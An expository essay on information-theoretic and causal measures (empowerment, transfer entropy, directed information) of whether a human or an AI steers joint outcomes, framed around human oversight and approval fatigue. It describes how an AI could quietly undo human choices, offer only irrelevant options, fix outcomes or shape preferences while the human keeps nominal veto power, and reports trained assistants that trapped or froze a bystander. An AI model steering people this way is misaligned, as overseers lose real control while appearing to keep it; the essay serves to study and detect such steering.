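# Directed information and causal influence as measures of who steers human-AI systems

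## The problem and the tools needed to state it

When a person and an AI system act together, the outcome usually depends on both, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much each contributes. Most of these measures come from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and from the study of cause and effect. Some measure what a party could bring about, while others measure how its behaviour actually affects the outcome. The two kinds can give very different answers about who decides the outcome in one common arrangement, where a person can overrule an AI at every step but almost never does.

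Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has asked many of its users for permission before running a command or modifying a file, and they can refuse each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a few months later, reports 97%.

That figure shows little by itself. Most of the commands were probably safe and routine, as Anthropic concedes, and someone who agrees with a command has no reason to refuse it. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the assistant proposed, so they were not approving everything. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.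 Every tester could have refused it, but only 143, or 13.6%, did. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was using the result to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

For these testers, refusing was a nominal option, meaning a choice the human is formally able to make, whether or not she ever makes it and whether or not it would change anything that matters. Rules for human oversight rely heavily on such options. The EU AI Act, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises it, requires that overseers can intervene in a system and can reverse, override or disregard its outputs. It also calls for them to stay alert to their own over-reliance, which is harder to check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*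 (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. A veto gives an overseer causal power at most, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that effective oversight also requires access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

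Users who rarely refuse an agent's requests may still control it, though, by interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users accustomed to confirmation prompts approve without scrutiny. But it also reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often and interrupt the agent more often. These users had shifted some of their control from answering prompts to interrupting, which a count of refusals would miss.

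### Potential and exercised influence

A party's potential influence is what it could bring about if it used its actions to the full, while its exercised influence is what its actual behaviour contributes to what happens. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) drew this distinction in *Quantifying Causal Influences* while choosing a formula for the strength of an influence. Suppose that X influences Y and nothing else connects the two. One candidate is mutual information, which depends on how X in fact varies, and which they described as the factual influence. Another is channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any pattern of variation in X could produce, which they described as the potential influence.

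They preferred mutual information to capacity because capacity gives weight to values of X that rarely or never occur, and sparse data offer little evidence about the effects of those values. This is a good reason, but it causes a serious problem for oversight, where the rare values matter. An override is a rare value of X almost by design, and an emergency stop exists only for the rare occasion when someone needs to use it.

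In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) treat empowerment, a capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world, as the influence she could exercise. They give a separate quantity for the influence that her pursuit of a goal actually generates. They warn that none of the quantities they compare is the amount of control the human exerted.

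### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that happens one time in ten has 0.469 bits, because an observer who always bets against it will usually be right. A certainty has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

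I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once an observer knows X. Take a lamp with faulty wiring. On nine evenings in ten it is on when its switch is up and off when the switch is down, and on the tenth it does the reverse. Someone sets the switch each evening by tossing a coin. The lamp is then on half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. To an observer who knows the position of the switch, the only open question is whether tonight is a faulty evening, and that is worth 0.469 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Swapping X and Y in the formula gives the same number, since the lamp is as good a clue to the switch as the switch is to the lamp. Mutual information has no direction, which is awkward in a measure of who influences whom.

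A channel is a rule that assigns a probability to each output for each input, and the faulty wiring is an example. A channel's capacity is the maximum of I(X;Y) over all the ways of choosing inputs, with the rule held constant. For this lamp the coin toss is the best input, so the capacity is also 0.531 bits. If the household instead leaves the switch down on nine evenings in ten, the lamp is on 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 for evenings with the switch up, plus 0.9 × 0.1 for faults with the switch down). Its entropy is then 0.680 bits, and the mutual information drops to 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. If nobody touches the switch, the mutual information is zero. The capacity is 0.531 bits in all three cases, because the wiring is the same.

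Often there is a third variable, Z. Conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y|Z), is the average information that X and Y share once an observer knows Z. Suppose a staircase has one switch at the bottom (X) and one at the top (Z), and the lamp (Y) is on when exactly one of them is up. If two people set the switches by separate coin tosses, knowing the bottom switch alone doesn't help predict the lamp, so I(X;Y) = 0. Given the position of the top switch, the bottom one determines the lamp, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use this arrangement, an exclusive-or gate, to reject two older measures of causal strength, which average over the top switch and so find no influence from the bottom one.

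Conditioning can hide influence as well as uncover it. Suppose a motor copies the position of the top switch (Z) to the bottom switch (X), and only the bottom switch is wired to the lamp (Y). An observer who knows the top switch's position learns nothing more about the lamp from the bottom one, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0, even though the bottom switch controls the lamp. Janzing and colleagues also raise this problem. It is a concern wherever one party mostly copies another.

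### Observing a variable and setting it

Two quantities can share information without either influencing the other. A barometer reading predicts a storm because falling air pressure causes both. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. The graph for this example has arrows from pressure to the barometer reading and to the storm, but none between the reading and the storm.

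An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x, to distinguish it from P(y | x), the probability of y when someone observes that X is x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. She eats a banana on 26% of days and has the deficiency on about 69% of those, so eating a banana is a strong sign of the deficiency. The probability of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 on days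 she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days she does not. If a coin toss decides whether she eats one, eating a banana no longer indicates the deficiency, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The mutual information between bananas and migraines is about 0.2 bits in the observed data and zero under this intervention.

A free choice is not automatically an intervention in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets a barometer's dial as she pleases, but only after looking at the air pressure. Her dial may still predict storms, but it does not cause them. Similarly, someone who approves an AI's proposals clicks freely, but only after reading the recommendation, so a log of her clicks is observational data. To learn what happens under do(her choice), someone would have to set her choice independently of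 the AI's recommendation. A smaller change than setting a variable is to cut one arrow and feed independent input into the cut end. Janzing and colleagues base their measure, arrow strength, on this operation.

### The approval example

A very small model is enough to compare the measures. In each round an AI recommends one of two options, A = 0 or A = 1, each with probability one half. The human sees the recommendation and makes a choice H, which equals A with probability 0.97. Whether she deviates does not depend on which option the AI recommended. The outcome O is whatever she chose, so O = H, and each round starts afresh. The causal graph is a chain:

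A → H → O.

The 97% is an assumption for illustration. It matches the approval rate in Claude Code, but a permission prompt offers one proposal to accept or refuse, and most proposals are harmless, whereas here the two options are on an equal footing. The model also assumes that no outside factor affects both the AI and the human. In practice the two often agree because they look at the same evidence, and in those cases some of their agreement doesn't come from either influencing the other.

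Two numbers follow at once. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.5, so

H(O) = 1 bit.

No variable can share more than that with the outcome of a single round. The other number is the uncertainty about whether the human will deviate, an event with a probability of 3%:

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 = 0.152 + 0.043 ≈ 0.194 bits.

The human chooses differently from the AI in about three of a hundred rounds. She could have done so in any round, and the outcome would have followed her choice. The share of the one bit attributed to the human depends on the measure.

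The model doesn't explain why she follows the recommendations. The same record could come from a careful reviewer who checks every recommendation and finds fault with 3% of them, or from someone who stopped reading them months ago and occasionally presses the wrong key.

### Steering behind open options

In the approval example as it stands, the AI can affect the outcome only if the human follows it, perhaps out of habit. Small changes to the model give the AI other ways to do so.

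The AI might undo her choices. If she picks 1 against its advice, its next action quietly restores 0. Or it might offer her only choices that do not matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a robot that gives a person full control of a board of switches but blocks every step towards anything she might want. The AI could also hold the outcome fixed, so that O is 1 whatever she picks and whatever it recommended. Finally, if the AI has shaped what she wants, she can choose freely and get exactly what she chose, and the result is still the AI's doing in some sense that is hard to define.

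Each of these changes can happen without removing either of the human's two nominal options per round in the original example. Each can also be harmless. People follow good advice out of habit. A spelling corrector undoes what its user typed, usually to the user's benefit, and a machine guard keeps the blade still whatever the operator presses. Teachers change what their pupils want, and most parents welcome it. A measure that gives the same result for these cases as for a takeover is of little use for detecting takeovers.

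## Empowerment: what each member could bring about

Empowerment is the best-known measure of potential influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* as a general motive for animals and robots. They noticed that a bacterium with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank and a person with more money in the bank all have more options. They wanted a single number for how much an agent can do in its current situation.

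Their agent has actions it can take and a sensor through which it perceives results. Suppose it carries out a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, starting at time t, and then reads its sensor state S at time t+n. For each action sequence, the workings of the world give each possible sensor reading some probability. That makes the world a channel, and the agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

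E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

in bits, where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing action sequences at random. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will", whose actions don't depend on the state of the world. This excludes common causes of the barometer-and-storm kind. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment: An Introduction*, make the point explicit by defining the channel through interventions on the actions.

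This is called open-loop empowerment because the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance and observes the result only at the end. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a closed-loop form, in which later actions can respond to earlier results.

If each action sequence has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. In a ten-by-ten maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can step in four directions or stand still. There are 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but most of them end in the same few cells. From the worst-placed cell, the agent can reach 11 cells, which gives an empowerment of 3.46 bits. From the best-placed cell, it can reach 46, which gives 5.52 bits.

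An agent's empowerment depends on what its sensor covers. In another example, an agent can push a box that it cannot perceive, and its empowerment is the same everywhere in the grid. When the sensor also captures the box's position, empowerment rises near the box, although the agent's actions have the same effects as before. Anyone who reports an empowerment value therefore has to say which outcome it refers to.

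When results are noisy, counting them no longer works. The usual method is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which finds the best mix of actions by repeated reweighting. Take an emergency stop that works half the time. If the operator leaves it alone, the machine keeps running, and if she presses it, the machine stops with probability 0.5. Begin by supposing that she presses it half the time, so that the machine runs in 75% of cases. Then calculate, for each action a, how far its results depart from this average:

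d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

This gives 0.415 bits for leaving the button alone and 0.208 for pressing it. The next step multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The probability of pressing falls from 0.5 to 0.464. Further rounds bring it down to 0.4, where both actions have the same d of 0.322 bits, which is the capacity. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so every action needs a nonzero starting probability, even one the operator has never used.

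### One value for each party

When a human and an AI act together, the effect of the human's actions depends partly on what the AI does. To calculate her empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the AI's policy π fixed, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and average over it:

p(s′ | s, a_human) = Σ π(a_AI | s) P(s′ | s, a_human, a_AI),

where the sum is over the AI's actions. The AI becomes part of her environment, much like the faulty wiring of the lamp. Swapping the roles gives the AI's empowerment. Each value describes one party given how the other behaves, so a change in one party's behaviour can change the other's value while the equipment stays the same.

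The staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one of two switches is up, is an extreme case. If the person at the top always leaves her switch down, the person at the bottom controls the lamp and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the person at the top sets her switch by a coin toss that the person at the bottom can't see, the lamp is on half the time whatever the person at the bottom does, and he has 0 bits. The same applies with the roles reversed, so each person has 1 bit if both leave their switches alone and 0 bits if both toss coins.

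Other agents have similar effects in continuous systems. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent it cannot predict accurately. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat everyone else's actions as noise in each agent's channel. They simulated two pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic tendon, each driven by a motor controlled to raise its own pendulum's empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and restrain the other. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could stand and had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant pendulum has. When one motor was instead controlled to raise the other pendulum's empowerment, that other pendulum stood up with less torque than it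 needed alone. Total empowerment changes from case to case, so one party can gain empowerment without the other losing it.

In the approval example, let the result be the outcome O. The human's choice fixes the outcome, O = H, so her two actions have two certain results and her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For the AI, hold the human's behaviour fixed. The recommendation then reaches the outcome with an error rate of 3%, an even mix of recommendations is the best input, and the capacity is

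1 − 0.194 = 0.806 bits.

The human ranks first, although she follows the AI's advice in 97 rounds out of a hundred. Her value is 1 bit however often she follows it, and the AI's can't exceed that. The AI would have 0.989 bits if she followed its advice 99.9% of the time, and 1 bit if she always did. If she did the opposite of what it recommended 97% of the time, it would again have 0.806 bits, since it could steer her just as well by recommending the option it didn't want. When she follows the advice 97% of the time, the two values add up to 1.806 bits, for an outcome with only 1 bit of entropy, so they can't be shares of it.

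### When the AI undoes the choice

Empowerment does detect an AI that cancels the effects of what the human does. Suppose each round of the approval example has two steps. In the first, the human's choice sets the outcome as before. In the second, the AI restores whatever it had recommended, and nothing she does in that step can prevent it. Her one-step empowerment is the capacity from her choice to the outcome after the first step, which is 1 bit. Her two-step empowerment is the capacity from everything she does in both steps to the final outcome, which is 0 because that outcome is the AI's recommendation whatever she does.

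Now suppose the AI restores its recommendation in only nine out of ten cases. If she agrees with the AI, the result is certain, and if she disagrees, her choice stands with probability 0.1. This is the emergency stop example with a less reliable button, and her two-step empowerment is 0.055 bits.

To get these answers, the analyst has to look far enough ahead and include the AI's reaction. The one-step value stops too early, and a two-step value calculated as if the AI did nothing in the second step would be 1 bit, which is wrong for this AI. If the human has hardly ever disagreed with the AI, there may also be little evidence of how it reacts when she does. No fixed horizon is completely safe, because a reaction can come after it ends. For example, a two-step calculation would miss a reset in the third step. Salge and colleagues also point out that the number of action sequences grows exponentially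 with the horizon.

The choice of result matters here as well. If the final state includes a log of the human's clicks, the log depends on her choice, and her two-step empowerment is 1 bit again. The closed-loop version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, which takes the whole course of events as its result, would also give at least 1 bit, because her choice stands for one step before the AI removes it. The later outcome alone is therefore a better result for detecting an undone choice.

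Some systems reduce another party's empowerment on purpose. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes computer-game opponents that raise their own empowerment while minimising another agent's. But low empowerment can be harmless. For example, a machine guard leaves the operator with zero empowerment over the blade, and she probably prefers it that way.

### Actions the human would never take

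The definition takes a maximum over the ways a person could act, so a person's habits don't affect their own empowerment. Even the testers who let Anthropic's dangerous command through each had one bit of empowerment over whether it ran.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment doesn't account for bounded rationality, the limits on how well people choose. They want a measure of power that can also include what humans know about the AI's actions. Ignorance is a serious problem for the definition of empowerment. If only one of a keypad's ten thousand codes opens a door, a visitor who doesn't know the code has 1 bit of empowerment over the door, the same as the owner, because one code opens it and the others don't.

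Part of this problem can be fixed within the definition. Salge and colleagues distinguish the capacity for a known state of the world from the capacity after averaging over what the agent does not know. If all ten thousand codes are equally likely to be right, every code the visitor might enter has the same chance of opening the door, so her averaged capacity is 0, while the owner still has 1 bit. This fix requires describing what the person knows, which may be difficult for someone supervising an AI. It also does not account for bounded rationality, since an owner too flustered to enter the code correctly still has 1 bit.

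Heitzig and Potham replace capacity with individual power, a score computed from the probabilities that a human would attain each of a set of goals if she pursued it. They compare the two measures for a single choice in which every possible outcome is one of the goals. If the human always picks the best action for her goal, the simplest form of individual power is at least as large as empowerment. This no longer holds when they model her as boundedly rational, because her errors reduce individual power but leave empowerment unchanged.

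A good reply to the objection about habits is that a measure of options ought to ignore them. Salge and colleagues say that the maximum assumes an agent free to act, whatever its usual strategy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the maximising behaviour to score a situation, not to predict what the human will do. They add that she is not at fault for leaving capacity unused, since someone pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits, however much the channel could carry. A measure that depended on use would give odd results. A train passenger who has never pulled the emergency cord would have less control over the train than one who pulls it every week. And if an AI's advice improved, its user would seem to lose options simply because she found fewer mistakes to correct.

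This reply seems right about options. But it means empowerment cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from an inattentive one, since both have 1 bit of empowerment. It also doesn't help with the keypad, because not knowing a code isn't a habit.

Much recent work drops the maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the human's actual actions and future states. Despite its name, this measures exercised influence. In the approval example, its value depends on whether the AI's recommendation counts as part of the current state. If it doesn't, the human's choices look like fair coin tosses that determine the outcome, and her effective empowerment is 1 bit, most of which comes from the AI's recommendation. If it does, the only uncertainty is whether she will deviate from the recommendation,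 and the value is 0.194 bits.

### Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment

An assistant that gives people more options might help them without knowing what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in a grid where four blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. When it was trained to raise the person's empowerment, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also succeeded every time and took only 2.6 steps. When the true goal was not among its candidates, its success rate fell to 55%, in part because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. Real people steering a simulated lunar lander also did better with an assistant trained to increase their options, but it measured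 those options by the spread of end states in simulated runs, a cruder quantity than empowerment.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to programming assistants. They trained a language model to complete code that was easy to predict and to stop where the programmer's next move became uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 participants, 78% preferred this assistant to a standard model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (word fragments). It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with the standard model's 333.

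In both cases the assistant had only one person to consider. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. Their environments are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant learns from rewards that depend only on the user. Some assistants learned to raise the user's effective empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

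Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight. An assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, for which they used one that acts at random. They also give a sufficient condition for this to happen. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, over the states it visits. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander is then worse off overall whenever

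ηδ > ε.

This is little more than a restatement that the losses exceed the gains, but it does identify the assistant's behaviour as the cause. A grid may have a narrow passage that the assistant could block to the user's advantage, but the bystander loses nothing until the assistant blocks it.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

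| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of training is statistically significant only in the last two rows. A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often.

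In one of the four layouts with the most severe disempowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. In these three cases the bystander could still attempt every move, so a list of nominal options would have shown no loss. In the fourth, whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, the assistant froze them.

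The definition counts any drop below the random reference as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could meet it in about half of the layouts by chance. Rates between 27% and 61% are therefore weak evidence that disempowerment is the normal result, while the 96% rate is much stronger evidence. The random reference is also a poor stand-in for having no assistant, because it moves boxes too and, where freezing is allowed, presumably sometimes freezes the bystander.

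As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, which was an arbitrary choice, and they see no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

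Their estimates also depart from their definition, which rightly includes the trained assistant's policy. The published estimation procedure starts from a state the assistant has reached and simulates three steps in which every agent other than the bystander, including the assistant, moves at random. It can therefore detect a box the assistant has already put in the bystander's way, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that waits for the bystander to act and then undoes the action could look harmless in these estimates, just as the AI in the approval example does when the analyst assumes it will do nothing in the second step.

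## Directed information and transfer entropy: influence read from behaviour over time

Empowerment depends on what a person could do, so it stays the same whether she always or never follows an AI's advice. Transfer entropy and directed information instead use a record of what the person and the AI actually did in each round. They measure, in bits, how much one party's moves help to predict the other's next move, which is evidence of exercised influence.

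### Transfer entropy

Mutual information has no direction, but a dated record lets us add one by comparing what one party did earlier with what the other did later. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that this delayed mutual information also includes whatever the two share because of their common history. In one of his simulations, a row of coupled elements settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, although they were only repeating themselves and no new information passed between them.

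His remedy was to start from a prediction that already uses Y's own past, and measure how much the past of X improves it:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, y⁽ᵏ⁾, x⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | y⁽ᵏ⁾, x⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | y⁽ᵏ⁾) ].

Here y⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k states of Y and x⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l states of X. The fraction compares the probability of Y's next state given both histories with its probability given Y's history alone. If X's history makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The sum averages this logarithm over all possible next states and histories. The result is a conditional mutual information, so the name "transfer entropy" is a misnomer, as the online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) points out. Transfer entropy is zero in the two-step pattern because each element's own past already predicts its future.

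Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath. This fits his observation that the patient's bursts of breathing seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold. He added that both signals might instead be responding to an outside trigger.

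### Directed information

Directed information has its origin in work on two-way communication by the engineer Hans Marko, who published it in English in 1973. As Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) recount in *Directed Information*, Marko applied his theory to two monkeys and distinguished two patterns of dominance from their sequences of actions. In 1990 James Massey modified Marko's measure into the form now in use:

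I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹), summed over t = 1, …, n.

Xᵗ means X's moves up to and including step t, and Yᵗ⁻¹ means Y's moves before step t. Each term is the information that X's moves so far give about Y's current move, beyond what Y's own past gives. Unlike the ordinary mutual information between the two whole sequences, directed information doesn't count the information that X's later moves give about Y's earlier ones.

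Suppose a radio station announces the result of a coin toss every evening, and a listener writes down each result the next morning. Over n days the two sequences share n − 1 bits, because the listener doesn't write down the last result until day n + 1. The directed information is n − 1 bits from station to listener and 0 from listener to station.

The two directions always add up in this way. Massey's conservation law is

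I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ),

where the last term is Σ I(Yᵗ⁻¹; Xₜ | Xᵗ⁻¹). Everything the two sequences share therefore divides into a flow one way and a flow the other way. Unlike the two parties' empowerment values, these flows are true shares, although what they divide is the information the parties have in common and not control over the outcome.

The law treats X and Y differently. X's current move can count towards Y's, but Y's current move can't count towards X's, because the formula assumes that X moves first within each step. Separating out the moves made in the same step gives, for each step,

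I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹) = I(Xᵗ⁻¹; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ | Xᵗ⁻¹, Yᵗ⁻¹).

The first term on the right is transfer entropy with the full history. So transfer entropy is the per-step version of directed information when the same-step term is zero and the histories k and l are long enough to include everything relevant. Directed information grows with the length of the record, so researchers usually divide it by the number of steps.

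### The approval example

In each round the AI recommends before the human chooses, so the recommendation counts as the earlier move. The rounds are independent, and each one adds I(A;H) = 0.806 bits to the flow from AI to human. The flow from human to AI is zero because her past choices don't help predict the next recommendation. All the information they share is therefore counted as flowing from the AI, whereas empowerment ranked the human first in the same situation.

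The flow from the human to the outcome is 1 bit a round, which gives her full credit even for the rounds where she did what the AI recommended. An analyst can also condition on the recommendation, using the version of directed information for three sequences:

I(Hⁿ→Oⁿ ‖ Aⁿ) = Σ I(Hᵗ; Oₜ | Oᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ).

This reduces the flow to 0.194 bits a round. Both values match those for her effective empowerment.

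| Flow in the approval example | Bits per round |
|---|---|
| AI to human | 0.806 |
| Human to AI | 0 |
| Human to outcome | 1 |
| Human to outcome, given the recommendation | 0.194 |
| AI to outcome | 0.806 |
| AI to outcome, given the human's choice | 0 |

A chain rule connects the last four rows and gives two ways to divide the outcome's 1 bit between the AI and the human. Taking the AI first gives 0.806 to the AI and 0.194 to the human, while taking the human first gives 0 to the AI and 1 to the human. The AI moves first, which is a reason to prefer the first division, but both are mathematically valid.

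The flow from AI to human can also be a false alarm. In one of Marko's two patterns, which he labelled "dictator", one party behaves less predictably than the other and sends it more information than it receives. The AI in the approval example fits this description. Its recommendations are coin tosses, with 1 bit of uncertainty per round, while the human's choices have only 0.194 bits left once the recommendation is known. But a weather forecaster also fits it if the listener takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain.

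The measure can also miss steering. If the AI recommends option 1 in nine rounds out of ten, and the human still follows its recommendation 97% of the time, the flow from AI to human drops to 0.346 bits a round. If the AI recommends option 1 every time, the flow is zero, because a constant recommendation can't improve any prediction of what the human does next. Yet she now picks option 1 in 97% of rounds, when without advice she might have picked something else. Exercised influence in this sense requires the AI's recommendations to vary.

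### Moves made in the same round

Schreiber's form of transfer entropy uses only earlier steps. If a step is a whole round of the approval example, earlier recommendations give no information about the current choice, so the transfer entropy from AI to human is zero. The AI's entire influence is in the same-step term.

That term is symmetric, so it doesn't show who leads. If the analyst assumed that the human moves first in each round, the conservation law would assign all 0.806 bits to her influence on the AI. If the analyst counted each party's current move as an influence on the other's, the flow would be 0.806 bits in each direction, and the total would be twice the information the two sequences share. The order of moves has to come from knowledge of the system. *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (2012) states that researchers measuring causal influence between two processes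 assume that each Xₜ happens before Yₜ.

Amblard and Michel (2012), in *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs*, find it surprising that researchers so often overlook influence within a step, since early researchers on the subject understood it clearly. They also show that directed information no longer divides neatly into transfer entropy and a same-step term once other processes are involved. Some of this difficulty appears in the approval example, where the human's flow to the outcome is 0.194 bits when conditioned on recommendations up to and including the current round, but 1 bit, as if there were no AI, when conditioned only on earlier recommendations.

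Finer timing solves the problem here. If the log records the recommendation at one step and the choice at the next, transfer entropy with a history of one step recovers the 0.806 bits per round. It would still miss advice that the human acts on several rounds later, unless the history is long enough to include that advice. This fix may be impossible if the log stores only one line per round and doesn't record who moved first.

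### Closed-loop empowerment and plasticity

Directed information also explains how to define empowerment for someone who reacts to events as they unfold. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, studied agents that act on what they perceive, and Abel and colleagues take over his definition of closed-loop empowerment:

E = max I(actions → observations),

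where the maximum is over every way of choosing each action in the light of what has happened so far.

Mutual information would not work in this formula. The listener who writes down last night's coin toss shares n − 1 bits with the radio station, and a maximum over mutual information would count this as control over the broadcasts. Directed information from the listener's notes to the broadcasts is correctly zero.

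Abel and colleagues call the opposite flow plasticity. An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions, or how far what it sees changes what it does. They treat agent and environment as interchangeable because each receives signals and responds, and the environment may itself be another agent. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In their poker example, Alice's influence on Bob's play and Bob's responsiveness to Alice are the same number.

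The same definition covers both potential and exercised influence. When the maximum is taken over many possible environments, plasticity is the most that any of them could make the agent respond. When the set contains only one environment, plasticity is the flow that actually occurs. For the human whose AI always recommends option 1, that flow is zero, but another AI could still influence her by 0.806 bits a round.

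Suppose a person is learning to rely on an AI. At first she ignores it and agrees with it half the time by chance, so her plasticity is 0. Her plasticity rises to 0.189 bits a round when she follows the AI in 75% of rounds, 0.531 bits at 90% and 0.806 bits at 97%. By the mirror result, the AI's empowerment over her choices grows by the same amounts, although nothing about the AI has changed. Some of this growth may be good, since a person with zero plasticity would ignore even an accurate warning.

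Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize both plasticity and empowerment over the same period. For a given pair of parties, this follows from the conservation law, because the two flows add up to the mutual information, which can't exceed 1 bit per round for two sequences of binary moves. A human who takes in 0.806 bits a round from the AI's recommendations can therefore send back at most 0.194 bits a round to influence later recommendations. This limit applies only to the parties' influence on each other, not to her empowerment over the outcome. Abel and colleagues also note that an agent may alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

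Adaptation often takes longer than a round, so generalised directed information extends the measure to any two stretches of time. One window covers part of X's sequence and another covers part of Y's. For each step in Y's window, the measure adds the information that X's window up to that step gives about Y's move, given Y's whole past and everything X did before X's window opened. An analyst could use it to measure how far a month of AI advice affects a person's choices in the following month.

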